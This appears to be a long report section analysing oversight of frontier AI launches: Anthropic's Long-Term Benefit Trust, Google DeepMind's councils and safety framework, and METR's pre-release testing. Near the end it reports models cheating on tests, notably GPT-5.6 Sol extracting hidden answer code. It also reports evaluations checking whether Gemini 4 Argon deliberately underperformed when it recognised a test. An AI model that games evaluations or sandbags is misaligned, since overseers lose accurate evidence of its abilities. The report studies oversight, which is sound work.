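In October 2026, the Trust had four members. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists them as Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating. The fifth seat had been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme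 Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic explained that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic" and that those chosen have no financial stake in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms, and loops notes that the trust agreement may contain further rules for selecting them. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence, and called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

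The rule against financial stakes is an advantage over the board. If a three-month delay cut Anthropic's market value by tens of billions of dollars, the trustees would lose nothing as shareholders. But the rule doesn't cover what trustees might gain later. A trustee who hopes for an executive job has some reason to stay on good terms with the executives, though Cuéllar's move is not evidence that he went easy on the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for auditors who move to developers, and the same rule would make sense for trustees.

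Trustees also advise the company they oversee. Anthropic wrote that Bernanke would contribute to its economic research and other areas of its work. Advising is a good way for trustees to learn what is happening inside the company, but it could make them slower to criticise work they helped to shape.

### The directors the Trust elects

The Trust's main power comes from Class T stock, which only it holds. These shares have no economic value and generally carry no vote on ordinary shareholder business, but they let the Trust elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic introduced this power gradually. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the Trust, described the number of directors it could elect as growing over time.

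According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can now reject the Trust's choice for one of the four seats, held by a "designated" director, or the Trust's decision to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Anthropic's employees then vote on it. The company has created a class of stock for employees other than the co-founders, with votes on a few limited matters, presumably including this one.

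Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on the nominating committee, which acts as a check on the Trust. Nasdaq, where Anthropic sells its shares, requires most companies to have an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the Trust controls a majority of the board. This exemption allows an executive to serve on the committee.

Suppose the trustees lose confidence in all four of their directors at Heron's developer because the directors keep approving launches too quickly. The trustees can replace three of them without anyone's permission. If the nominating committee refuses to remove the fourth and employees support that director, the board has three new directors chosen by the Trust, three elected by the founders, and one who kept the job because of the employees' support. The Trust then needs that director's vote to win.

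Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic's employees include many of the people who understand its models best, and they might vote to protect a safety-minded director from careless trustees. But employees who own shares also profit from launches. At OpenAI in 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned largely because employees revolted.

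### How stockholders can change the arrangement

The lawyers' account also describes a "failsafe" that lets a supermajority of stockholders amend the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The share of votes required rises as the Trust gains power. This protects investors if the trustees behave badly, but it also makes the Trust's independence depend partly on the people it is supposed to restrain.

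Outsiders had difficulty checking the rules governing the Trust before the public offering. loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, its basic legal charter, that let shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's special shares into ordinary ones required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of shares. loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have bound the Trust to elect directors in a certain way.

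After Anthropic filed its S-1, Stokel-Walker reported that changing the structure would be very difficult and would need substantial agreement from several parties. The founders are probably the most important party. If their special share counts towards the supermajority, outside investors can't reach that supermajority without the founders. This would make the Trust much safer from impatient shareholders but dependent on the founders' goodwill.

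The founders may not keep control of Anthropic. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once enough of them have left. According to KSL, once most of the co-founders are gone and their special share no longer exists, Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes hostile takeovers harder. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to its mission acquires the Trust's shares. Directors would still have to follow the company's rules on public benefit.

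### What version 3.2 gave the Trust

The Trust can elect directors, but that is a slow way to influence a launch. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust some more direct powers in version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) authorised the Trust to request external review of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers, and made regular briefings a formal requirement.

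The briefings cover model training, tests of dangerous abilities, safeguards and risk analyses. They should help trustees spot a problem before a finished report arrives, although Anthropic hasn't set a minimum frequency. The Trust can also reject reviewers that executives propose, which matters because a company that picks its own reviewers can avoid the harshest ones.

The power to request a review is probably the most useful of the three. The Trust can request a review of the entire report or just the section on biology, and Anthropic has agreed to carry it out. A trustee who doubts an argument about Heron's filter therefore no longer has to choose between trusting the company's specialists and firing a director.

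However, an external review can easily finish after the model has launched. Suppose the executives approve Heron's report on 1 June and plan to launch on 15 June. The trustees receive the report on 2 June and immediately request a review. The company has a week to send the report to the reviewers and asks for comments within 30 days, so the reviewers might not finish until 9 July. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a launch until a review is finished. It is working towards having external reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may eventually require this.

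The Trust's best-documented actions are its appointments to the board. Outsiders would find it harder to learn whether it had requested a review, because the review can be private and the policy does not require Anthropic to announce the request. This is a weakness in an otherwise sensible reform. A review may need to be private when it covers the details of a flaw in a filter, but Anthropic could still disclose that the trustees had asked for one.

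These powers are also less secure than the Trust's shares, because they come from a voluntary company policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The trustees can't veto a change that would remove these powers, though they could replace directors who voted for it. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between late February and early July 2026.

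### Checks by employees

Anthropic shares every final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, partly so that enough people can compare it with the public version and object if the redactions hide something important. Until July 2026, all staff with regular security clearance received the full report. They now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information is both important to the assessment and too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

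That is a reasonable concern, since a report might describe exactly how to defeat a safeguard. Two hundred readers is still far more people than sit on any committee. But Anthropic doesn't specify how it chooses them, and a group drawn mainly from the teams that wrote the report would be less likely to criticise it. The readers also receive the final report, so any who didn't give feedback earlier may first see the argument after the executives have accepted it.

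Employees who think the company has broken the policy can report it, anonymously if they wish. They can choose from several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate, keep a record and protect the employee from retaliation. In March 2026, it published a more detailed policy that also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

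The board gets a quarterly update on all these reports, including those that investigators found to be baseless. Seeing them all may help directors notice a pattern, such as repeated weak complaints about rushed testing. Anthropic must promptly notify the board of a confirmed violation that creates a material safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to send the quarterly updates or violation notices to the Trust, even though trustees have more freedom than most directors to act on bad news.

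Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid criticism of the company) to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Employees could therefore go public if every internal channel fails, although they would presumably still have to protect confidential information.

As at OpenAI, an employee who merely disagrees with a decision has no violation to report. An employee who objects to Heron's filter would do better to say so in feedback on the draft, since that feedback will at least reach the board and the Trust.

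### The annual review of procedure

About once a year, Anthropic hires an outside organisation to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedural commitments. This is a compliance review as Homewood and colleagues define the term, and Anthropic specifies that the review will not cover "substantive outcomes".

The Trust's power to approve reviewers covers external reviews of Risk Reports and doesn't appear to extend to this one. Anthropic's rules on reviewers' expertise and conflicts of interest also appear in the section on Risk Reports. The company therefore has more freedom in choosing who checks its procedures than in choosing who critiques its risk analysis. The policy also doesn't require it to publish the findings of the procedural review.

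In October 2024, Anthropic reported problems it had found in its own review of its first year under the policy. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the text. Some evaluations did not use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests weren't designed to show that a model was as far from a dangerous threshold as the policy required.

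The three-day delay was trivial, but the weaker testing methods could have mattered more, because a model that performs below its real ability may look safer than it is. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk and said it had started tracking the gaps in its methods. It also doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that the shorter deadline produced rushed work. That may have been a good decision, but an annual compliance review can't prevent a company from loosening its rules.

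### The officer, the board and the Trust compared

| Question | Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes it? | The policy doesn't specify | The Trust elects four directors, though employees may vote on one; the founders control the election of the other three | Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic |
| Who pays it, and what stake does it hold? | Anthropic employs the officer; the policy sets no limit on shareholdings | Members include two co-founders and a partner at an investment firm | Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the Trust's shares have no economic value |
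| Who sets its scope? | The policy, which the officer interprets | Company law and the charter; the board also approves changes to the policy | The trust agreement and charter, plus the policy for Risk Reports |
| What can it see? | The full report and all comments | The full report, internal feedback and updates on suspected violations | The full report, internal feedback and regular briefings |
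| When does it report? | Before the company approves a Risk Report | Usually after executives approve it | Usually after executives approve it |
| What can it stop? | It can apparently withhold approval of a report or a model | It can overrule executives, and can reject a report that relies heavily on marginal risk | It can reject a report that relies heavily on marginal risk; otherwise it acts through directors |
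| What can it publish? | The policy gives it no separate right to publish | The policy gives it no separate right to publish | The policy gives it no separate right to publish, but it can request a public external review |

The officer sees the most and acts earliest, but depends on the company for a job. The trustees don't have that dependence, but they see the least and act last. A dangerous launch is most likely to go ahead if the officer agrees with the chief executive and the trustees find out too late.

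### Is the Trust a weak check?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that outsiders couldn't know how much power the Trust had because they didn't know how easily stockholders could take it away. If the supermajority required to do so were low enough, or a few large investors held enough votes, the trustees might have to avoid any decision those investors disliked. The post also noted that the company and certain long-term stockholders could enforce the trust agreement, though the terms were unclear.

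The Trust is in a stronger position today than when the post appeared. It has since gained the right to elect a majority of the board, and the founders' votes make it harder for outside investors to organise against it. The Trust may also be able to influence directors without confronting them, because they have a reason to listen to trustees who can remove them.

But the Trust has not always made full use of its rights. In late October 2026, the board still had a vacancy, five months after Kreps resigned from a seat that the Trust fills. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by others. Under the charter in force before the public offering, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, according to loops. If the board had split evenly over whether to stop a launch, Dario Amodei might have cast the deciding vote on his own decision. The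 company may since have changed the tie-breaking rule, but while the seat is empty, the directors chosen by the Trust would still not be a majority.

Accounts also differ on what the Trust can block. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the Trust as able to block important company decisions under terms that Anthropic hadn't disclosed. In loops's reading of the earlier charter, Anthropic only had to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that the Trust could try to prevent them through its directors. Neither account establishes that the trustees can veto an ordinary launch.

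OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has clearer authority to halt a release than Anthropic's trustees do. According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general explicitly allows the committee to do so even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The trustees have fewer financial conflicts than OpenAI's directors, but would usually have to persuade or replace someone else to stop a release.

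Mowshowitz raises a different objection, that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees in October had built a career in AI safety research, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the Trust's areas of expertise. Bernanke's experience of a financial crisis and Stubbs's of large scientific projects are valuable. Trustees can also ask outside specialists to examine technical claims, but they first have to notice that a claim needs examining.

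The Trust seems better suited to protecting Anthropic's mission from investors than to protecting the public from management's mistakes. Investors who wanted the company to abandon safety work would have to overcome opposition from the founders, the trustees and the directors the trustees elect. But if the founders wrongly believed Heron was safe, they could release it before the trustees finished reading the report.

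## Google DeepMind's internal councils

Google DeepMind is the AI division of Google, which is owned by the public company Alphabet. Several groups of staff and executives review its models. The Launch Review forum approves releases, and the other groups mostly advise. Google has published much less about how these groups reach decisions than OpenAI and Anthropic have about theirs. In 2025, it removed the names of its councils from its safety framework.

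### Who advises and who approves

The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the council's chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the division's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility. The council's role is "advising and partnering with" the teams that do this work.

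The council also has some influence over launches. In a report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Google (2025) said that the council comments on early safety assessments while a model is in development and later reviews test results. Its decisions then "inform releases". That wording suggests that somebody else makes the final decision, although few product teams would lightly disregard the chief operating officer's views.

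Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Legg's council works with Ibrahim and King's council on extreme risks from powerful future systems.

The Launch Review forum has the clearest authority. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes it as the forum "which approves model releases". Products built on a model go through separate reviews. If Heron's developer worked this way, the forum would review Heron, and other reviewers would later examine the search tool or phone assistant that used it. The product reviewers might catch a problem that the forum missed, but they might also assume that the forum had already dealt with the biology filter.

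The AGI Futures Council is the most senior group and the least involved in individual launches. Its members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board. They discuss the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including technical safety, scientific projects and international standards, and make recommendations to the board and management. Some directors therefore discuss safety regularly, but Google doesn't describe the council as reviewing individual models.

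The people who lead these reviews also helped write the framework. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists King and Demis Hassabis, the division's chief executive, among the leaders of that year's revision and acknowledges contributions from Ibrahim and Legg. They presumably understand the framework very well, but they are less likely than a newcomer to notice what it leaves out.

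### How a safety case reaches a decision

Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Heron's release process would start with tests for dangerous abilities. Google's main capability thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without extra safeguards could contribute to severe harm. In April 2026, Google added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. It also sets alert thresholds just below the critical ones, so that staff can plan a response before a model reaches a critical level.

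If Heron reached the critical threshold for biology, staff would develop safeguards, try to break them, and write an assessment of the remaining risk. In the assessment, they could consider how many people would get access, how often people had attempted similar misuse, and what other companies' models already offered. They would also write a safety case. For a model that had reached only the lower threshold, the risk assessment would be enough.

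Both documents would then go to "the appropriate governance function", which would have to decide that the remaining risk was acceptable before Heron could go on public sale. If staff later made a material change to the safety case, they would send it back for another review.

Google has made approval a condition of release, which on paper is stronger than OpenAI's process, in which the Safety Advisory Group only makes a recommendation. But the strength of that condition depends on who gives the approval, which Google doesn't specify in the framework. The "function" could be a council, a committee of lawyers and safety staff, or a single executive who also wants to launch the model.

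Google also has fewer checks than OpenAI or Anthropic on the use of the argument that a competitor's model is already just as dangerous. Staff can weigh this argument among other considerations without additional approval or a public announcement.

Use by Google's own employees gets less review. For dangers such as help with biological weapons, Google requires approval of the safeguards only before external release, because it believes background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with misuse by insiders. Google's staff could therefore use a model like Heron for months before the governance function considered its filter, although Google would still have to secure the weights.

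The rules are stricter for models that might speed up AI research or undermine human control. Google requires approval before "high-risk" internal uses of these models, such as automating AI research or building the company's security systems. Version 3.0 referred instead to "large scale" internal use. The new wording is better in one respect, because a small team that gives a model control of security software can create more danger than thousands of employees using it to write emails. But someone has to decide which uses are high-risk, and a team that wants to start quickly has a reason to think its own project is not high-risk.

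The second exception covers small, private releases to outsiders, such as a few trusted testers. For these releases, Google can skip the full assessment of dangerous abilities if the governance function accepts the remaining risk. This is sensible, since outside testers often need a model before Google has finished its own tests, but it means the first people outside Google to use a model may get it before anyone has completed the full assessment.

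The framework includes no right of appeal. Suppose the head of responsibility at Heron's developer thinks the filter is too weak, but the launch forum approves the model anyway. She could presumably take her objection to the chief executive, since Google mentions "escalation procedures". But she would not be guaranteed a second hearing, and the company would have no stated duty to record her objection or pass it to the board. At Anthropic, directors and trustees would at least receive the internal feedback on the Risk Report.

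### How the councils' names disappeared

The earlier version 2.0 of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) was somewhat more specific. It named three groups that might approve the response plan for a model that had crossed an alert threshold: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google-wide Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council also had to check periodically how the company was implementing the framework.

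Google listed the three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so any one of them might have been enough. It named them only for response plans. The safety case went to "the appropriate corporate governance body", which Google didn't identify.

In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dropped all three councils' names. Two months later, a comparison of developers' risk governance by the Future of Life Institute (2025) still had to cite version 2.0 to identify the councils.

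| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a safety case | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | "The appropriate governance function" | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Councils named | Three, as examples of bodies that approve response plans | None | None |
| Who checks that Google follows the framework | The AGI Safety Council | No named body | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review Google's own assessment |
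| Releases that need approval | General public release | External release, plus large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research | External release, plus high-risk internal use of models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control |
| Pausing work | A response plan may put deployment or development on hold | No explicit mention | No explicit mention |

The rules' coverage has clearly improved, but over the same period Google made it harder to tell who applies them. Version 2.0 required approval only for general release. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it extended the requirement to internal use because models with advanced research abilities can also be dangerous inside the company.

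The removed sentence about pausing was not a firm commitment, since it said only that a response plan "may involve" a pause. Google still promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But the old sentence covered development as well as release, and it showed staff that stopping work was a legitimate option. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute called for Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments".

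Version 3.1 added a three-sentence section on governance. In it, Google describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews. Google says responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but does not state what they are.

A member of the research organisation GovAI made much the same complaint in the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. They welcomed the lower thresholds, the stronger security standard and the clearer account of risk management, but called the governance section "thin", objecting that Google hadn't explained who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. They also noted that the framework now refers to "Google" where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind". That could mean some decisions have moved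 higher up the company, or it could just be a change of style.

Google does not explain in version 3.1's list of changes why it dropped the names. A plausible reason is that large companies reorganise often, and a general term saves them from revising the framework each time. Google also presents the document as early work that it expects to change substantially. But it named the Launch Review forum in its progress report two months before it published version 3.1. It could have used the same name in the framework, or kept a current list of the responsible bodies on its website.

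### The release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in two stages. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Kavukcuoglu announced the model on 30 September and promoted it for coding, office work and cyber defence. Google at first withheld it from the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu announced that everyone could use it.

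The delay suggests that safety concerns can affect a launch at Google, at least for a short time, but it reveals less about the councils. The Launch Review forum might have insisted on a limited release, or product managers might have planned one from the start, as companies often do with new software. The exception for small, private releases might also have applied, so the first users could have had Argon before Google finished its main assessment.

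Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It covers misuse of the model for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google assessed Argon against its capability thresholds in each area, and outside organisations also ran tests. Separate chapters cover how well the safeguards resist attempts to get around them and the risk that people could lose control of the model.

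A company might prefer to avoid some of these topics. The biology chapter covers whether Argon recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed, the problem that made OpenAI's results for Astra harder to interpret. The alignment assessment covers cheating and whether the model oversteps its instructions.

Google's general account of its process suggests that the Launch Review forum approved the release. If Argon had reached a capability threshold, the framework's governance function would also have had to accept the remaining risk. The same people may fill both roles. Google's description of the forum doesn't name its members or explain how they decide, and even a very detailed test report can't show how hard they questioned the staff who ran the tests.

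The public can check some of Google's claims about Argon better than others. Anyone with an account can try to get past the filters, and researchers can compare Google's results with their own or look for gaps in its reasoning. They can't do the same for the finding of "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Under the framework, Google can judge this partly from information about its own progress, such as how much faster its researchers now work. Only Google has that information, so an internal reviewer matters most for this kind of claim.

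*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which presented Google's approach to the model's safety and security, appeared about two hours after the general release. Readers who found a weakness in that approach could still ask Google to change or withdraw Argon, but they couldn't influence the decision to launch.

The same difficulty arose with Gemini 2.5 Pro, when outside reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind's scheming safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy the model. Google would need to disclose who read the safety case, when they approved it, and whether they attached any conditions, since publishing more of the evidence would not answer that question.

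### A division of a large public company

Being part of Alphabet gives Google DeepMind some advantages for safety. Google has experienced lawyers, compliance staff and security teams, and a model launch probably goes through more of their reviews than it would at a small company. Alphabet also earns money from many other products. If Heron's developer were a division of such a company, a three-month delay might barely affect the parent's profits, so the parent's directors could agree to it more easily than the directors of a company that sells only AI.

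But a parent company's size also creates pressure not to delay a release. The company may have planned to put Heron in its search engine, phones and office software on the same day, so a delay would disrupt several other divisions. The head of safety would then have to persuade executives whose own launches had nothing to do with biology.

Each layer of review also belongs to the same corporate hierarchy. Ibrahim, King and Legg work for Google DeepMind, senior managers answer to Google's leadership, and Alphabet's directors answer to its shareholders. Google DeepMind has no equivalent of OpenAI's safety committee, which belongs to a nonprofit with a charitable purpose, or Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Both arrangements have serious weaknesses, but they give somebody outside management a formal reason to put the public first.

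Alphabet's board is the last check. Alphabet (2026) told shareholders in its proxy statement that the directors help to "maintain strong oversight" as the company invests. Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026) reports that the board created a Risk & Compliance Committee in October 2025.

In its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), SHARE, a Canadian organisation that promotes responsible investment, urged Alphabet's shareholders to vote for a proposal on the board's oversight of AI. SHARE, Parnassus Investments and the Danish pension fund PFA wanted Alphabet to add responsibility for AI development and deployment to the charter of the board's audit committee. SHARE (2026) argued that the board had "eliminated clear accountability" for AI's growing risks.

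The new committee may not resolve that criticism, because a board can assign risk in general to a committee without making anyone specifically responsible for AI. But an audit committee already oversees a company's accounts, and might not be the best group to judge whether a biology filter works. A committee with technical expertise and its own access to safety staff would probably help more than adding a line to a charter.

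Shareholders rejected the proposal in June, with 3.7 percent of votes in favour. Alphabet's founders hold shares with extra votes, which makes it hard for any such proposal to pass. But a proposal to give every share one vote got 31.1 percent at the same meeting, so the founders' votes don't fully explain the result. Most other investors evidently didn't want this change either, or didn't think it important enough to oppose the board.

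### Applying the seven questions

| Question | Responsibility and Safety Council; AGI Safety Council | Launch Review forum | AGI Futures Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes it? | Unclear; the known leaders are Google DeepMind executives | Unclear | Unclear; members are senior Google managers and Alphabet directors |
| Who pays it, and what stake does it hold? | Google employs the known leaders; any limits on shareholdings are unclear | Presumably Google staff; any limits on shareholdings are unclear | Google and Alphabet pay the members; any limits on shareholdings are unclear |
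| Who sets its scope? | Google, through its AI Principles and internal rules | Google; it covers model releases | Google; it covers long-term questions about AGI |
| What can it see? | The first council sees early safety assessments and test results; the second council's access is unclear | Unclear, though it presumably receives the main safety documents | Unclear |
| When does it report? | The first council gives feedback during development and before release; the second council's timing is unclear | Before release | On no known release schedule |
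| What can it stop? | Both could approve response plans under version 2.0; their current powers are unclear | It can presumably refuse a release; whether executives can overrule it is unclear | Nothing; it makes recommendations |
| What can it publish? | No known right to publish separately | No known right to publish separately | No known right to publish separately |

The Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C− for governance and accountability in July 2026, compared with a B for Anthropic and a C for OpenAI. The institute said it was unclear "which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership". The forum's power to approve releases doesn't show that it can do this, because its members may be executives themselves or report to the people who want to launch.

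The institute recommended that the company establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and commission an independent audit. A risk officer would give employees and directors a specific person to hold responsible, but would still work for Google. An auditor could check the forum's records to see how often it had delayed a model or demanded changes. If the forum had never done either, the auditor would have good reason to ask whether it really reviewed launches or just approved them.

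## Promises to seek outside experts, and testing before release

Most of the people who review launches at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work for the company or oversee it. All three companies also let outside organisations test their models, but their frameworks mostly let them decide when to ask for outside help and rarely oblige them to act on it. Outsiders test many leading models before release, but they often have little time and mainly study what a model can do, which is only part of what a company needs to know before releasing it.

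### What the frameworks promise

The strength of a promise to consult outside experts depends on its verb and its conditions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses both "will" and "may", while the section on outside experts in its newer Frontier Governance Framework uses only "may". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy combines a usual practice with a duty that applies in two situations.

| Kind of help | Commitment | Who triggers it | Does the clause require a reply or publication? |
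|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: outside tests of dangerous abilities | "Will" work with third parties if it deems deeper testing warranted, "when available and feasible" | OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI: outside attacks on safeguards | "Will" work with third parties if it deems this warranted and good testers are available | OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI: expert opinion on the evidence | The Safety Advisory Group "may opt to get" one | The group | No, but the opinion becomes part of the group's evidence |
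| OpenAI: expert input under the Frontier Governance Framework | "May solicit and obtain input" | OpenAI | No |
| Anthropic: comments on a draft Risk Report | Usually asks trusted outsiders | Anthropic | The two deciding executives receive the comments |
| Anthropic: external review of a Risk Report | Must obtain one if the Trust asks, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research | The Trust, or whoever declares the report significantly redacted | The review can be private |

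OpenAI's "will" is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI judges whether the conditions apply. If Heron's developer had made the same promise, its staff could keep it without outside testing by deciding that their own tests of Heron's biology skills were clear enough, or that no qualified laboratory was free in the six weeks before launch.

The clause on expert opinions is more useful than the word "may" makes it sound, because the Safety Advisory Group can ask for an opinion when its members doubt the evidence. These experts don't have to know much about AI. For example, Heron's developer might ask a virologist whether the model's laboratory advice would work. But the developer wouldn't have to reply to the virologist, and the public might never learn what the virologist said.

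The Frontier Governance Framework's weaker wording is odd, because OpenAI wrote the document to explain how it complies with the law. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to use independent external evaluators unless an exemption applies, yet OpenAI writes that its consultations "may include" such evaluators. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI follows the Code more strictly than this wording implies or expects to rely on the exemptions.

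Anthropic's current wording is firmer than in 2025, when its policy only allowed it to "solicit external expert input". Skipping outside comments on a Risk Report would now depart from the company's usual practice but would not break a rule. The duty to obtain an external review is stronger because the Trust can trigger it without management's agreement.

At Google, outside advice matters only if it persuades the unnamed governance function that must accept a model's remaining risk. The exception for small, private releases at least lets trusted testers look for problems early.

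Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have also published frameworks. METR's survey of such frameworks found that developers generally intend to have some external oversight, but that intention doesn't commit them to consulting outside experts at any particular time. xAI has, however, given one tester more than five weeks for testing, over twice as long as METR had with some of Anthropic's leading models in 2026.

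### METR's tests of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names METR and the company Frontier Design among the outsiders who tested the model before release. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR worked without pay and had ten business days to send requests to the model through an API. It used five tasks, one of them based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible (METR, 2026).

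METR said that it wasn't trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it hadn't assessed the model's alignment. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of its pace of development because of AI, and that external testing had produced findings "consistent with this determination". That may well be true, but ten days of tests can easily be consistent with a claim about a whole company's research without doing much to confirm it.

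METR learned much more from a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which it published six weeks later. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic shared internal training data and let METR interview staff. METR estimated, with wide uncertainty, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. The study shows how much a tester can miss without internal data, though it doesn't prove that the short test was wrong, since the two exercises addressed somewhat different questions.

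Anthropic evidently had METR's findings on Opus 5.5 before the launch, because METR drafted a summary for the system card and Anthropic reviewed it. It is less clear whether the executives had read the findings when they decided to go ahead. Once a company has chosen a launch date, a finding has to be quite alarming to change its plans.

Anthropic had more time to act on the findings about Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) recorded its observations on 23 September and published them on 9 November. It judged the model a substantial step above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. However, a model tested early can change before release. In a later study, METR calls the tested version "Model 3 Early", so Anthropic may have continued to train the model after METR examined it. A company that wants both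 early warnings and evidence that the finished model is safe needs to have the model tested twice.

### What has changed since o3

In April 2025, METR complained about how little time it had been given to test OpenAI's o3 model before release. The time available still limits what METR can conclude. In June 2026, it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model had completed in METR's earlier tests, so METR couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would require more time, evaluations and information.

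METR now seems to get more information, at least from some developers. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI's effect on research. It could also read the model's reasoning during its ten business days of access. METR based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it and on background trends, and supplemented these with its own tests. This is probably a better way to judge a model than relying on a handful of tasks, but it makes the outside tester depend on the company to choose and report the evidence fairly.

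The test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows why METR needs this information. METR often measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model succeeds at it about half the time. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For GPT-5.6 Sol the following June, METR (2026) got wildly different answers depending on how it treated cheating, such as extracting hidden code that described the expected answer:

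- If METR counted cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11 hours.
- If it counted cheating as success, the estimate was more than 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure.
- If it discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400.

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI to conclude that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI had been fairly open by the standards of pre-release testing, giving METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and accounts of incidents inside the company. But METR's conclusion still depended partly on evidence that it hadn't produced and could only partly check.

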